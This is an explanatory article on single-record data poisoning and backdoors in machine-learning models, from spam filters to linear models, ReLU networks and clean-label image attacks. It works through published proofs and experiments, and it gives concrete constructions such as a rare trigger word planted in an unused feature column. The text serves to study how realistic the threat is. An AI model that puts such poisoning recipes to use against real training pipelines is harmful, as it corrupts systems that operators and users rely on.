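# One-sample data poisoning: how realistic is an attack with a single training record?

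## What one-sample poisoning is and what it requires

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker plants or alters training examples so that the resulting system behaves as they want, without touching the finished system or its code. In most research on poisoning, the attacker controls a sizeable share of the examples. One-sample poisoning is the limiting case, in which the attacker controls only one.

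Spam filters are an old target for data poisoning and make a simple example. Suppose a company retrains its filter every week on messages that employees report, either as spam or as legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocked. Training adjusts the filter until its classifications fit those reports. Each reported message and its label form a record, which is one item of training data. In other systems, a record may be a row in a table, an image with its label, or a document. The training pipeline includes every step from collecting, cleaning and selecting the reports to producing the updated filter.

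Now a firm that is bidding for a contract with the company sends it an advertisement stuffed with the names of a competing bidder, its products and its staff. An employee reports the thing as spam, quite rightly. At the next retraining those names count as more typical of spam than before, and if the shift is large enough, the competitor's bid goes to the junk folder. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, described this attack in 2008 and tried it, with many messages, on a popular filter called SpamBayes. (Their imagined organisation trained on all the mail it received, so the attacker did not even need anyone to report the message.)

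This is targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on one chosen input that the attacker never touches. Here, that input is the competitor's bid, which nobody tampered with.

A backdoor, by contrast, is planted behaviour that the attacker sets off with a trigger, a specific change to an input. Suppose the attacker has an account at the company and reports a message containing an odd phrase, the trigger, as "not spam". If the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of good mail, the attacker can later add it to any junk message to reach the inbox. Mail without the phrase is classified as before, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), also describes indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to make the model worse at everything. It matters less here, since a single record that ruined a whole model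 would probably be the easiest kind to spot.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as not spam. These attempts relied on massive numbers of reports. One remedy he recommends is limiting how many examples each user can contribute, but this would not stop an attacker who needs only one.

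### How far one message moves the filter

SpamBayes is simple enough to show the effect of a single record by hand. For a given word, let $a$ be the share of spam messages in the training data that contain it, and $b$ the share of legitimate messages that do. The raw spam score of the word is

$$\text{score}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In an illustrative training set of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and no spam has a spam score of 0. Adding one spam message that contains the word raises its score to about 0.02. If the word occurs in only one legitimate message, the same addition raises its score from 0 to about 0.5. A single record therefore barely changes the scores of common words but can greatly change the score of a rare name. SpamBayes reduces this effect by pulling the scores of rare words toward a preset value. It also combines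 the scores of up to 150 words before it gives a verdict, so changing one name's score may not change the verdict.

A record's influence is how much a trained model changes when that record is added or removed. Nelson and colleagues asked which single attack message would have the most influence on an email filter. Words do not affect one another's scores, and raising a word's score never lowers the message's score, so the best attack on a known email is a message containing all of that email's words. But their experiments used many more than one attack message. With 100 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, and half of the target email's words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

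### The definition, and four things outside it

One-sample poisoning is an attack in which exactly one record in the model's training data is malicious. The attacker adds one record, $(x_p, y_p)$, where $x_p$ is the input and $y_p$ is its label, to $n$ clean records, and the operator trains the model on all $n+1$. The attacker adds a record rather than editing an existing one because editing normally requires breaking into the operator's database, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out.

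For backdoors, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, state what success means. The attacker submits the record together with a patch, a rule for adding the trigger to an input, and the poisoned model $f_{poi}$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\left[f_{poi}(\text{patch}(x)) = y_p\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

for ordinary inputs $x$ and a small failure probability $\delta$, while its error on unpatched inputs stays bounded. The probability on the left is the attack success rate. More generally, and for targeted poisoning too, that term means the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wants.

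One-sample poisoning is defined by the number of poisoned records in the training data, not the number of attackers, and accounts of small attacks often confuse the two. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired internet domains that the collection still pointed to. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the price at about $60. One attacker could make that purchase, but 0.01% of 400 million is 40,000 records. The same survey reports that 250 malicious documents are enough to backdoor language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents count as 250 records even if one person wrote them all.

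Each copy of a record also counts as a separate record. When Nelson and colleagues filled attack emails with an entire dictionary, 101 of them in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. The emails seem to have all carried the same word list, so the attack in effect used 101 copies of one record, and it tells us little about what a single copy would have done. Many training procedures go through the whole set several times, but this doesn't add records. Each time the model is updated on a record counts as an exposure, so one record in a ten-pass training run gets ten exposures.

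A chatbot may search a retrieval corpus, a store of documents it consults while answering, and repeat whatever it finds there. A malicious document in that store can corrupt an answer within seconds, without any training, and deleting the document removes it from future searches. Poisoning through training data is harder to undo, because the record's influence stays in the model after the record is deleted.

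A model can also be trained further on a single example, with no clean records to counteract it. Someone who can arrange this usually controls the training run, which is far more power than being able to insert one record among thousands. Results from that setting are no evidence that a single record can have the same effect in a large training set.

### Four premises

For one-sample poisoning to threaten a real system, four things must hold:

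1. The record gets into the training data.
2. It survives cleaning.
3. One record is enough to change the model as the attacker intends.
4. The attacker can exploit the change.

In the weekly filter example, the advertisement enters the training data only if it gets past the current filter, so that an employee sees it, and someone then reports it. The inclusion probability of a record is the chance that it ends up in the training data after the attacker submits it. Nelson and colleagues mostly assume inclusion, which they call the "contamination assumption". They argue that an operator who trains on all mail will include whatever the attacker sends, and that one who labels messages by hand will label the attack as spam because it is spam.

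Data cleaning can catch a poisoned record that has a broad effect on the model, but it may miss one with a narrow effect. The same authors tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if including it makes the filter clearly less accurate on other mail. In a preliminary experiment, the defence caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not distinguish emails aimed at a single future message from ordinary spam, because the message they were meant to affect had not arrived yet.

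To exploit the change, the attacker needs the bid to arrive while the poisoned filter is in use, before further retraining dilutes the effect, and to go unnoticed in the junk folder. With a backdoor, the attacker needs a way to send the system an input that contains the trigger.

The chance of the whole attack is the product of the four chances, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they are 50%, 80%, 10% and 50%:

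$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

The attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of its four steps, which here is 2%. If a better-designed record made the third step certain, a paper could report a 100% attack success rate, but the overall chance would rise only to 20% because the other three steps would be no more likely to succeed. The attack cannot work if any step has zero chance of success.

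A low success rate isn't always reassuring, though. An attacker who doesn't mind which company falls victim can try fifty of them. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. The bidder in the example doesn't have this option, because there is only one contract to win.

### What the attacker knows

The third premise depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has every record in the training set and knows how the operator trains can add a candidate record to their own copy of the data, train on it, and revise the record until it works. Peinemann and colleagues call this attacker omniscient and note that earlier proofs about single records all assumed such an attacker.

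The attacker in their own work has seen none of the individual records and knows only general facts: the maximum size of the inputs, the number of records, the type of model, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the range of the model's outputs. Some of their results require a little more, such as permission to query the finished model. They prove that this attacker can still succeed with one record against linear models and some neural networks. This matters because few outsiders could obtain a company's full training set, but many could make a fair guess at its general properties.

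An attacker who needs only general facts still needs some knowledge, and most outsiders can't look up the exact size of a private dataset. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey, similarly notes that the attacker in a "zero-knowledge" attack does in practice know something about the kind of data involved. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave the attacker less knowledge than most papers do. The attacker knew neither the face-recognition model nor its training data, yet planted backdoors with very few records, though more than one. It took 5 records among some 600,000 when the key was a single image, and around 50 when the key was a reusable pattern, such as a pair of glasses that anyone could wear.

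Knowing the training data is also different from knowing the target. The rival bidder may know nothing about the company's mail archive and still guess much of the wording of a competing bid. When Nelson and colleagues let the attacker guess 30% of the target's words, 300 attack messages changed the classification of 60% of targets.

### Possible and practical

One-sample poisoning is possible if it works for some record, training set and training procedure, which a single demonstration or proof can establish. It is practical if an attacker facing a pipeline they did not choose has a decent chance of success, at a cost below what they stand to gain. Showing that it is practical requires evidence of how often attacks succeed and what they cost, which no single demonstration can provide.

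Assuming an all-knowing attacker is often unrealistic, but Cinà and colleagues defend it as a worst case that is particularly useful for testing defences. Worst-case results become misleading when readers treat them as forecasts. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared published attacks and found that their reported success often depended on particular and sometimes unrealistic choices of model and training procedure.

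The attack is also limited by how much access outsiders have to training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that their training data was not accessible and 6.6% that it was public. Only 4.7% left both training data and model inputs open to outsiders, as a backdoor requires. Outsiders probably have more access than these figures suggest, because closed datasets often contain public material. Among respondents with inaccessible data, only 47.1% said that they used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

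The survey's main criticism of poisoning research is that it assumes the attacker controls too much of the training data, typically 10 to 30%. That criticism doesn't apply to a one-record attack, but an outsider may still be unable to place even one record where it will affect the model. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection most forcefully for large language models. It argues that researchers rarely justify the access they assume, that developers filter web text thoroughly before using it, and that later rounds of training can erase what the model learned in earlier ones.

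Peinemann and colleagues prove that a one-sample attack is possible under stated conditions. Of the four premises, they establish the third and take the first two as given. They assume that the record is already in the training set, and they say they did not study whether cleaning would remove it.

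## When one record provably suffices

Statisticians knew that one record could ruin a model long before anyone worried about attackers. They worried about accidents, such as a misplaced decimal point or a broken instrument that adds one wildly wrong value to a dataset. The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push the result as far off as they like. For the average of $n$ numbers it is $1/n$, because a single large enough entry can move the average anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, and a single extreme value barely shifts it, no matter how large that value is.

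Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, breaks down as easily as the average. Take 100 records that all have the input 1 and the label 1, and a model that predicts the label by multiplying the input by a single weight $w$. Least squares chooses the $w$ with the smallest sum of squared errors. If an attacker adds one record $(x_p, y_p)$, the result is

$$w=\frac{100+x_p\,y_p}{100+x_p^2}$$

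Without the extra record, $w$ is 1. A record with the input 1 and the label 10,000 raises it to 100, and a larger label would raise it further, without limit. But if the operator rejects any input or label larger than 1 in size, the attacker can at most lower $w$ from 1 to 0.98. One ordinary-looking record can barely change a weight that a hundred other records all help determine. To have a large effect, the attacker needs either an extreme record or a weight that the clean records affect little or not at all, and the proofs below use both.

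### Choosing the whole model

Most modern training uses gradients. A record's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the model's error on that record would rise if that weight increased. Training repeatedly averages the records' gradients and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Because each step follows an average, a single record can change the step by any amount if nothing limits the size of that record's gradient.

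Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for training that is spread over many computers. In each round, every computer (a "worker") sends a central server its estimate of the gradient, and the server averages them. One worker is "Byzantine", meaning that it may send anything at all. If it knows the other vectors $V_1,\dots,V_{n-1}$ and wants the average to equal some vector $U$, it sends

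$$V_n = nU-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}V_i$$

Suppose nine honest workers each send the number 1. A malicious tenth worker can make the average −5 by sending −59. If the server uses a weighted sum instead, the same method works unless the malicious worker's weight is zero.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed replacing averaging with a rule called Krum, which selects the vector closest to most of its neighbours and so ignores one far from the rest. Krum compares every pair of vectors, which is feasible for a few dozen workers but takes a great deal of computation for millions of records. Its guarantee also requires each honest estimate to be fairly accurate, but a gradient computed from a single record is usually very noisy.

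A malicious worker has more power than someone who poisons one record. The worker can send a new vector in every round, after seeing what the others sent. The poisoner has to choose the record before training starts, and the record's gradient then changes as the model changes.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, showed that for simple models one fixed record can be enough. In linear regression, any weights at which all the records' gradients add up to zero are optimal. The attacker can therefore choose target weights $\alpha$, add up the clean records' gradients at $\alpha$, and submit a record whose gradient $g$ at $\alpha$ cancels that sum. With the error $\tfrac12(\alpha^Tx-y)^2$, a record's gradient is $(\alpha^Tx-y)\,x$, so the input $x=g$ with the label $y=\alpha^Tg-1$ has the gradient $g$.

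In the example with 100 identical records, suppose the attacker wants $w=-3$. At that weight each clean record has a gradient of −4, for a total of −400, so the attacker needs a record with a gradient of +400. The recipe gives an input of 400, which is 400 times as large as any other in the set, and a label of −1,201. Putting these into the formula for $w$ gives exactly −3.

Hoang claims the same result for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, but the printed proof contains a small error and the claim is slightly too strong. A record has almost no effect on the weights once the model confidently predicts that record's label, so no single record can keep the model confidently wrong about the clean data. One record can still produce a weaker result, which is to set the weights to any direction the attacker chooses, provided the weights are small. The direction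 alone determines whether the model answers yes or no, so the attacker can dictate every answer, though not how confident the model is.

Hoang points out that limits on the inputs block this construction. Pixel values, for instance, run from 0 to 255, so no image can contain a pixel of 40,000. The attacker also needs the sum of all the clean gradients, which in practice requires having the training data.

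The paper's main theorem is about operators who replace the average with a more robust rule, such as a clipped mean, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Hoang proves that attackers can still make any model they choose a stopping point for training if the number of weights $D$ is at least $169H^2/P^2$, where $H$ is the number of honest records and $P$ the number of poisoned ones. Using a larger model cannot bring $P$ down to one, because the theorem also requires at least 1,024 weights and at least $6{,}272\,D\ln D$ honest records. Together these conditions imply at least 18 million poisoned records, so the theorem does not cover attacks with a single record.

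The intuition behind it does carry over. In a model with many weights, the gradients of honest records point in so many different directions that each record contributes little in any one direction. An attacker can concentrate a record's whole effect in one direction. Hoang estimates that this makes a poisoned record about $\sqrt{D}$ times as effective as an honest one if the attacker controls the input. An attacker who can only change labels does not have this advantage.

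### A backdoor without seeing the data

Peinemann and colleagues use the same geometry to drop the requirement that the attacker know the data. Their attacker tries only to plant a backdoor, not to control the whole model. They note that earlier general bounds on backdoors guarantee almost nothing when only one record is poisoned, because those bounds multiply the model's error by the ratio of total records to poisoned ones.

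The main results are about linear models, which are old and simple but still in use. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Amazon's SageMaker offers them for tabular data and also trains them for images, on top of a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. An attacker targeting an image model submits an image rather than the list, and may not find an image that produces the list they want.

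A linear classifier has a list of weights $f$, one for each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, $f^Tx$. A score of zero or more puts the input in class +1, which here is the class the attacker wants, and a negative score puts it in class −1. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2+C\sum_i \max\left(0,\;1-y_i\,f^Tx_i\right)$$

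The term inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a record on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall from that margin. The first term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. The constant $C$ sets how heavily errors count relative to that penalty.

A record pulls on the weights only while it has a shortfall. It pulls them in the direction of its own input, or in the opposite direction if its label is −1, with a force of $C$ times the input's length. Labels can only be +1 or −1, so the attacker can't use an enormous label as in the least-squares example, but they can increase the force by using a longer input.

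The attack then goes as follows.

**The attacker picks a direction at random**, without looking at the clean data, and submits a record $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction with the label +1. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given clean record. If we rotate the axes so that the clean record lies along the first one, and give the random direction length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is the random direction's first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each is $1/d$ on average and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784 and the typical cosine is 0.036, an angle of about 88 degrees.

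**The attacker allows for the worst clean record.** Among many records, a few will line up with the random direction better than is typical. Let $\tau$ be a limit that the absolute values of all the cosines stay below with high probability. To find the probability that all $n$ clean records stay below the limit, Peinemann and colleagues calculate it for one record and raise it to the power $n$. With 784 dimensions and 1,000 records, a limit of $\tau=0.17$ holds with a probability above 99%.

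**The record has to outpull the rest.** Suppose that training finished with a score below 1 for the poisoned record. That record would still be pulling on the weights. Measured along $x_p$, its pull is $Cr^2$. Against it, the $n$ clean records can muster at most $Cn\tau Rr$, where $R$ is the length of the longest clean record, and regularisation adds less than 1. So if

$$Cr^2 > Cn\tau Rr+1$$

the forces don't balance and the weights can still improve, which contradicts the assumption that training had finished. Solving for $r$ gives the length that guarantees the attack:

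$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

A record longer than this must end up with a score of at least 1.

To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds $B$ copies of $x_p$ to an input, where $B$ is a limit on the size of the model's scores for clean inputs. This raises the input's score by at least $B$. The score was no lower than $-B$ before, so it ends at zero or above, and the model puts the input in the attacker's class.

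The proof also covers software that trains linear classifiers by solving the dual form of the problem, as the popular LIBLINEAR library does, because both forms have the same optimum. But it assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real software only approximates.

In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, the attacker uses a direction in which the clean data hardly vary. Finding one takes some knowledge of the data. An attacker who picks the direction at random doesn't need this knowledge, but has to allow for clean records that counteract the poisoned one.

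### The unused column

The attack is easiest when the clean records have no component in the direction the attacker uses. In a table, such a direction could be a column that contains only zeros in the clean records. The cosine limit $\tau$ is then 0 and the bound reduces to $r>1/\sqrt C$, which does not depend on the number of clean records.

For example, suppose the spam filter from the previous section is a linear classifier with one column for each word in a fixed dictionary, and each column counts how often that word occurs in a message. Nobody who writes to the company uses the word "quincunx", so its column is always zero. The attacker reports the message "quincunx quincunx" as legitimate mail, which is class +1. This record has length 2 and lies entirely in the unused column.

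With $C=1$, training chooses the weight $w$ for that column by minimising

$$\tfrac12w^2+\max(0,\;1-2w)$$

As $w$ rises from 0, the second term falls faster than the first grows, until $w$ reaches 0.5. The record's score is then $2\times0.5=1$, the second term stops falling, and any further increase in $w$ would only add to the penalty. The weight therefore settles at 0.5. Suppose the filter gives ordinary messages scores between −3 and 3. Adding the word six times to a junk message raises its score by $6\times0.5=3$, so even a message that started at −3 reaches zero and gets through.

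A record of length 1 would work better than one of length 2, because it would leave a weight of 1 and the trigger would need only three repetitions of the word instead of six. A shorter record leaves a smaller weight because it pulls less, and a longer one does too because it reaches its score of 1 sooner and stops pulling. With $C=1$, a record of length $r$ leaves a weight of $r$ if $r$ is at most 1 and $1/r$ if it is larger. A record too short to satisfy the bound can therefore still plant a working backdoor, but the attacker will need a larger trigger. At length 0.1, which is possible in a column that takes fractions, the trigger would have to be 30.

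Peinemann and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind leaves the model's behaviour on clean data unchanged. Clean records have a zero in the unused column, so the weight there doesn't affect their scores, and the poisoned record has zeros everywhere else, so only that weight affects its score. The penalty on large weights is a sum of squares, so it splits in the same way. Training in effect solves two separate problems, and the poisoned record doesn't change the solution to the clean one. They checked this by adding an all-zero column to their datasets and comparing models trained with and without the poisoned record. On 100 random test inputs, the predictions were identical to two decimal places.

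The operator therefore can't discover the backdoor by measuring accuracy on clean data, however many test messages they use. This holds only while ordinary messages leave the column unused. If a garden designer starts writing to the company about quincunxes, some of those messages will trigger the backdoor by accident.

For directions that the clean data do use, Peinemann and colleagues prove the weaker result that the poisoned model's expected error on clean inputs is at most $n/(n-1)$ times its expected error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Both errors measure how far the model is from the best possible one. With 1,000 records the factor is 1.001. This reassures the attacker only if training with the poisoned record still produces a good model, which the bound doesn't establish.

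The damage should also be small because a very long record needs only a tiny weight along its direction to reach a score of 1, and that weight barely changes the scores of clean inputs nearly perpendicular to that direction.

### How long the record has to be

Without an unused column, the guarantee is expensive. Take $n=1{,}000$ clean records, a longest clean record of $R=1$, $C=1$ and $\tau=0.17$:

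$$r>\tfrac12\left(170+\sqrt{170^2+4}\right)\approx170$$

The poisoned record has to be about 170 times as long as the longest clean one. If clean scores lie between −3 and 3, the trigger is three times as long as that, about 510. An operator who sorted the records by length would see the poisoned one at the top. Whether real pipelines run such checks is a question about defences.

A record like this could not exist in many kinds of data. A 28-by-28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of at most 28, even if every pixel is white. A valid image could be 170 times as long as every clean one only if the clean images were all almost black. Random directions also contain negative numbers, which ordinary pixels can't represent.

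The required length grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean records. It is also greater when the data have few columns, because a random direction is then less reliably close to perpendicular to the clean records. The email dataset Spambase has 57 columns, and about 2,000 of its records served as training data in the experiments. To be 99% sure that every cosine stays below the limit $\tau$, the attacker would have to set $\tau$ to about 0.56. The bound would then require a record more than 1,100 times as long as the longest clean one.

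These lengths are sufficient for the attack but may be far longer than necessary. The proof covers the worst case, in which every clean record is as long as the longest one, lines up with the poisoned direction as closely as $\tau$ allows, still has a shortfall, and pulls against the attacker. In a real dataset, many records have no shortfall and so don't pull, and the pulls of the others partly cancel. Only experiments can show how much shorter the poisoned record can be.

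### Seven datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven public datasets, adding one poisoned record to each.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training records | Size of one record | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | spam or legitimate mail | about 2,000 | 57 numbers | linear classifier |
| Phishing | phishing or genuine website | about 5,000 | 30 numbers | linear classifier |
| Parkinsons | severity of motor symptoms, from voice recordings | about 2,000 | 19 numbers | linear regression |
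| Abalone | age of a shellfish, from its measurements | about 2,000 | 8 numbers | linear regression |
| MNIST | even or odd handwritten digit | 1,000 | 28 × 28 pixels | neural network |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicle or animal | 50,000 | 32 × 32 pixels, in colour | neural network |
| Covertype | type of forest cover, odd or even code | about 50,000 | 54 numbers | neural network |

On the five classification tasks, the attack success rate was 100% over ten random splits of the data.

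Regression is harder for the attacker, who wants the model to output a particular number and so has to adjust the trigger to each input. An attacker who could query the finished model freely did this perfectly. An attacker with one query or none had to estimate the model's predictions from the true labels of the test data, and was less accurate. Accuracy improved when the poisoned record was longer and when the model fitted the data well.

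The poisoned records were far shorter than the proof requires. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, they were no longer than the longest clean record, so a check on length alone would not have caught them. On Spambase, they were less than a thousandth of the length the proof requires. The trigger also stayed within the clean range on Spambase, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image. A record of normal length can still look odd, since a random direction in pixel space looks like static.

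Performance on clean data dropped modestly in some cases. In the August 2025 version of the paper, which used the low-variance directions, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.8% on Spambase and from 92.5% to 92.4% on Phishing. An operator would be unlikely to notice either change, especially without a clean model for comparison.

The same version also reports how the trigger affected unpoisoned models. On Phishing, only 0.02% of the inputs with the trigger received the attacker's label. On Spambase, an average of 18% did over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. One run at about 92% and four at zero would produce those figures, so the trigger seems to have worked without any poisoning in at least one run.

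A linear model has some weight in almost every direction that its data use, so a large enough trigger along any of these directions will push the score far up or down. An attacker who can use such a trigger, and can query the model to learn which way the score moves, may not need to poison anything. Poisoning helps the attacker most when the trigger is small, or when it lies in an unused column, where a clean model has no weight and the trigger alone would have no effect.

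The set-up favours the attacker in one way. For Covertype, Peinemann and colleagues rescaled the clean training data to a common range. An operator who doesn't know which record is malicious would rescale all the records together, which could change the poisoned record's length and direction.

### Neural networks

The proof for neural networks follows the same plan but needs stronger conditions. It covers ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero.

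The layers must have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output. The layers must also be very wide, and their weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. Theorists call this "lazy" training, and it describes some extremely wide networks fairly well. Lazy training makes the network predictable enough for Peinemann and colleagues to follow a record through it layer by layer.

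A wide random layer roughly halves the square of a record's length and changes the angle between two records by a known formula. If the angle going in is $\theta$, the cosine coming out is approximately

$$\cos\theta+\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

For two perpendicular records, this gives 0.32 after the first layer, 0.49 after the second and about 0.6 after the third. The poisoned record starts out nearly perpendicular to the clean data and becomes less so with every layer. Clean records can then counteract its effect more strongly, so the attacker has to compensate by making it longer.

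Making the poisoned record longer works for the same reason as in the linear case. The record's pull on the network's output grows with the square of its length, while the opposing pull of the clean records grows only in proportion to its length. Peinemann and colleagues prove that if the record is long enough, training raises the network's output on it until that output is close to the attacker's label.

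To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds $a$ copies of the poisoned record to an input $x$. Because the output scales with the input,

$$f(x+a\,x_p)=a\,f\!\left(x_p+\frac{x}{a}\right)\ge a\,f(x_p)-L\|x\|$$

Here $L$ is a local Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's output can change near $x_p$. Once $a$ is large enough, the first term on the right outweighs the second and the output is positive. The attacker needs to know such a bound to tell how large a trigger is guaranteed to work. For a linear model, the attacker needed only the limit on clean scores.

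"Very wide" is a demanding condition because the required width grows with $1/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ measures how far a layer may stray from its predicted effect on lengths. To predict the cosines to within 0.1, even in the most favourable case, $\delta$ must be below about 0.007, which makes $1/\delta^4$ roughly 500 million. The required width is this figure multiplied by an unspecified constant and by a measure of how spread out the data are, so it could be smaller for tightly clustered data. The networks in the experiments had three to five hidden layers, the widest with 2,048 units, so the theorem almost certainly does not cover them.

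The attack still worked on them. The evidence that it works on networks of ordinary size is therefore its 100% success rate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Covertype, which the theorem at most helps explain. The tested networks were small and basic in design, and they trained for 10 or 15 passes through the data on two-way classification tasks. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover networks with convolutions, which most image classifiers use, or attention layers, which language models use.

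### What the proofs take for granted

Peinemann and colleagues mostly assume that the poisoned record is certain to be in the training set. They briefly consider an operator who instead draws $n$ training records at random from a large pool in which a fraction $k/n$ is poisoned. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is then about $1-e^{-k}$, which is 63% for $k=1$ and 95% for $k=3$. But at $k=3$ the operator draws three poisoned records on average, so the attacker gets the higher chance only by giving up the one-record limit.

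The attacker's figures for $n$, $R$ and $C$ can be rough if they err on the safe side. The required length rises with $n$ and $R$ and falls as $C$ rises, so an attacker who overestimates the first two and underestimates $C$ still has the guarantee, at the price of a longer and more conspicuous record. (Whether an outsider could learn even rough values depends on the system.)

Peinemann and colleagues did not study detection, but they expect a poisoned record to be easy to hide in text or video, because there are so many reasonable-looking texts and videos that an attacker could find a usable direction among them. However, the proof relies on a direction drawn at random from all possible ones. An attacker restricted to plausible texts has far fewer directions to choose from, and the clean data may already use them.

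## One record in image classifiers and other deep networks

In image datasets, the backdoor records of Peinemann and colleagues look like static, and anyone sorting the images by hand would probably throw them out. Earlier researchers had tried to make a less conspicuous record, a single normal-looking image with the right label that makes the trained network misclassify one chosen image. By 2018 they had an attack of this kind that worked every time on a network whose operator retrained only the last layer.

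### Changing the model and changing the answer

Almost every record has some influence on the trained model, but a targeted attack needs one particular change: the model must give the target a chosen wrong label. Because training is partly random, a fair measure of what the record achieved is a difference between two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability that a model trained with the record assigns the attacker's label to the target, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the probability for a model trained without it. The attack success rate measures only $p_{\text{with}}$, so a useless record can look effective if clean models often misclassify the target. The difference between the two probabilities can be zero even when the record changes millions of weights.

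Measuring influence directly means retraining without the record, which takes too long to repeat for every record in a large set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated it with a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. An influence function gives the shift in the best-fitting weights when one record counts slightly more than the others. With $n$ training records, removing a record $z$ changes the model's error on a test input $t$ by about

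$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(t)^T\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error and $H$, the Hessian, measures how strongly the whole training set resists a move of the weights in each direction. A record that the model fits badly has a large gradient and so more influence. It also has more influence if it pulls in a direction where the other records offer little resistance, which is why the unused column in the previous section suited the attacker so well. But none of this affects the target unless the record's pull lines up with the target's own gradient.

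The estimate holds only for small changes. In the previous section's regression with 100 identical records, adding a record with the input 1 and the label 10,000 moves the weight by 99, and the influence function predicts 99.99. For a record with the input 400 and the label −1,201, it predicts a change of −6,404, but the actual change is −4. The formula leaves out the resistance that the new record adds, which is enormous when the input is this large.

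With ordinary records it does much better. Koh and Liang compared its predictions with actual retraining on MNIST, the handwritten digits, and found a close match for a linear model. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86. (That network had only 2,616 weights, so the result says little about large ones.)

### One altered picture in 1,800

Koh and Liang used the method for an attack. They took Inception v3, a pretrained image network, kept every layer except the last fixed, and trained the last layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 pictures of each. The classifier got 591 of 600 test pictures right. For each of those 591, they looked for an invisible change to a single training picture that would flip the prediction. They succeeded for 335, or 57%. Altering two training pictures flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

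The attack barely changed the picture's pixels, but it moved the numbers that Inception computes from them about as far as a typical picture lies from the centre of its class. Koh and Liang observed that the attack pushed the picture in a direction where the data varied little, and they expected attacks to become harder with more training pictures. Ambiguous pictures worked best. Altering one that showed both a dog and a fish flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's own dog.

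This attacker had a great deal of power, since they could edit a record already in the training set and retrain the model after every adjustment. The altered and original pictures also had to share the same 8-bit representation, so the change was smaller than the rounding in an ordinary image file. Taken literally, this requirement means that saving the picture in a standard 8-bit format would undo the attack.

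### An added picture of a dog

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked the same network on the same task by adding a record. "Clean-label" means that the attacker does not control the label and that a careful person would label the poisoned picture correctly.

Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer is a linear classifier on those features. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish. The attacker slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog but its features nearly match those of the fish, which is called a feature collision. Someone correctly labels the altered photograph "dog". Training then moves the boundary between the two classes until the altered dog is on the dog side, which puts the fish on that side too.

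The fish follows because a linear classifier can't give very different scores to nearly identical features. If $w$ is the list of weights, and $f(p)$ and $f(t)$ are the features of the poisoned picture and the target, then

$$|w^Tf(p)-w^Tf(t)|\le\|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|$$

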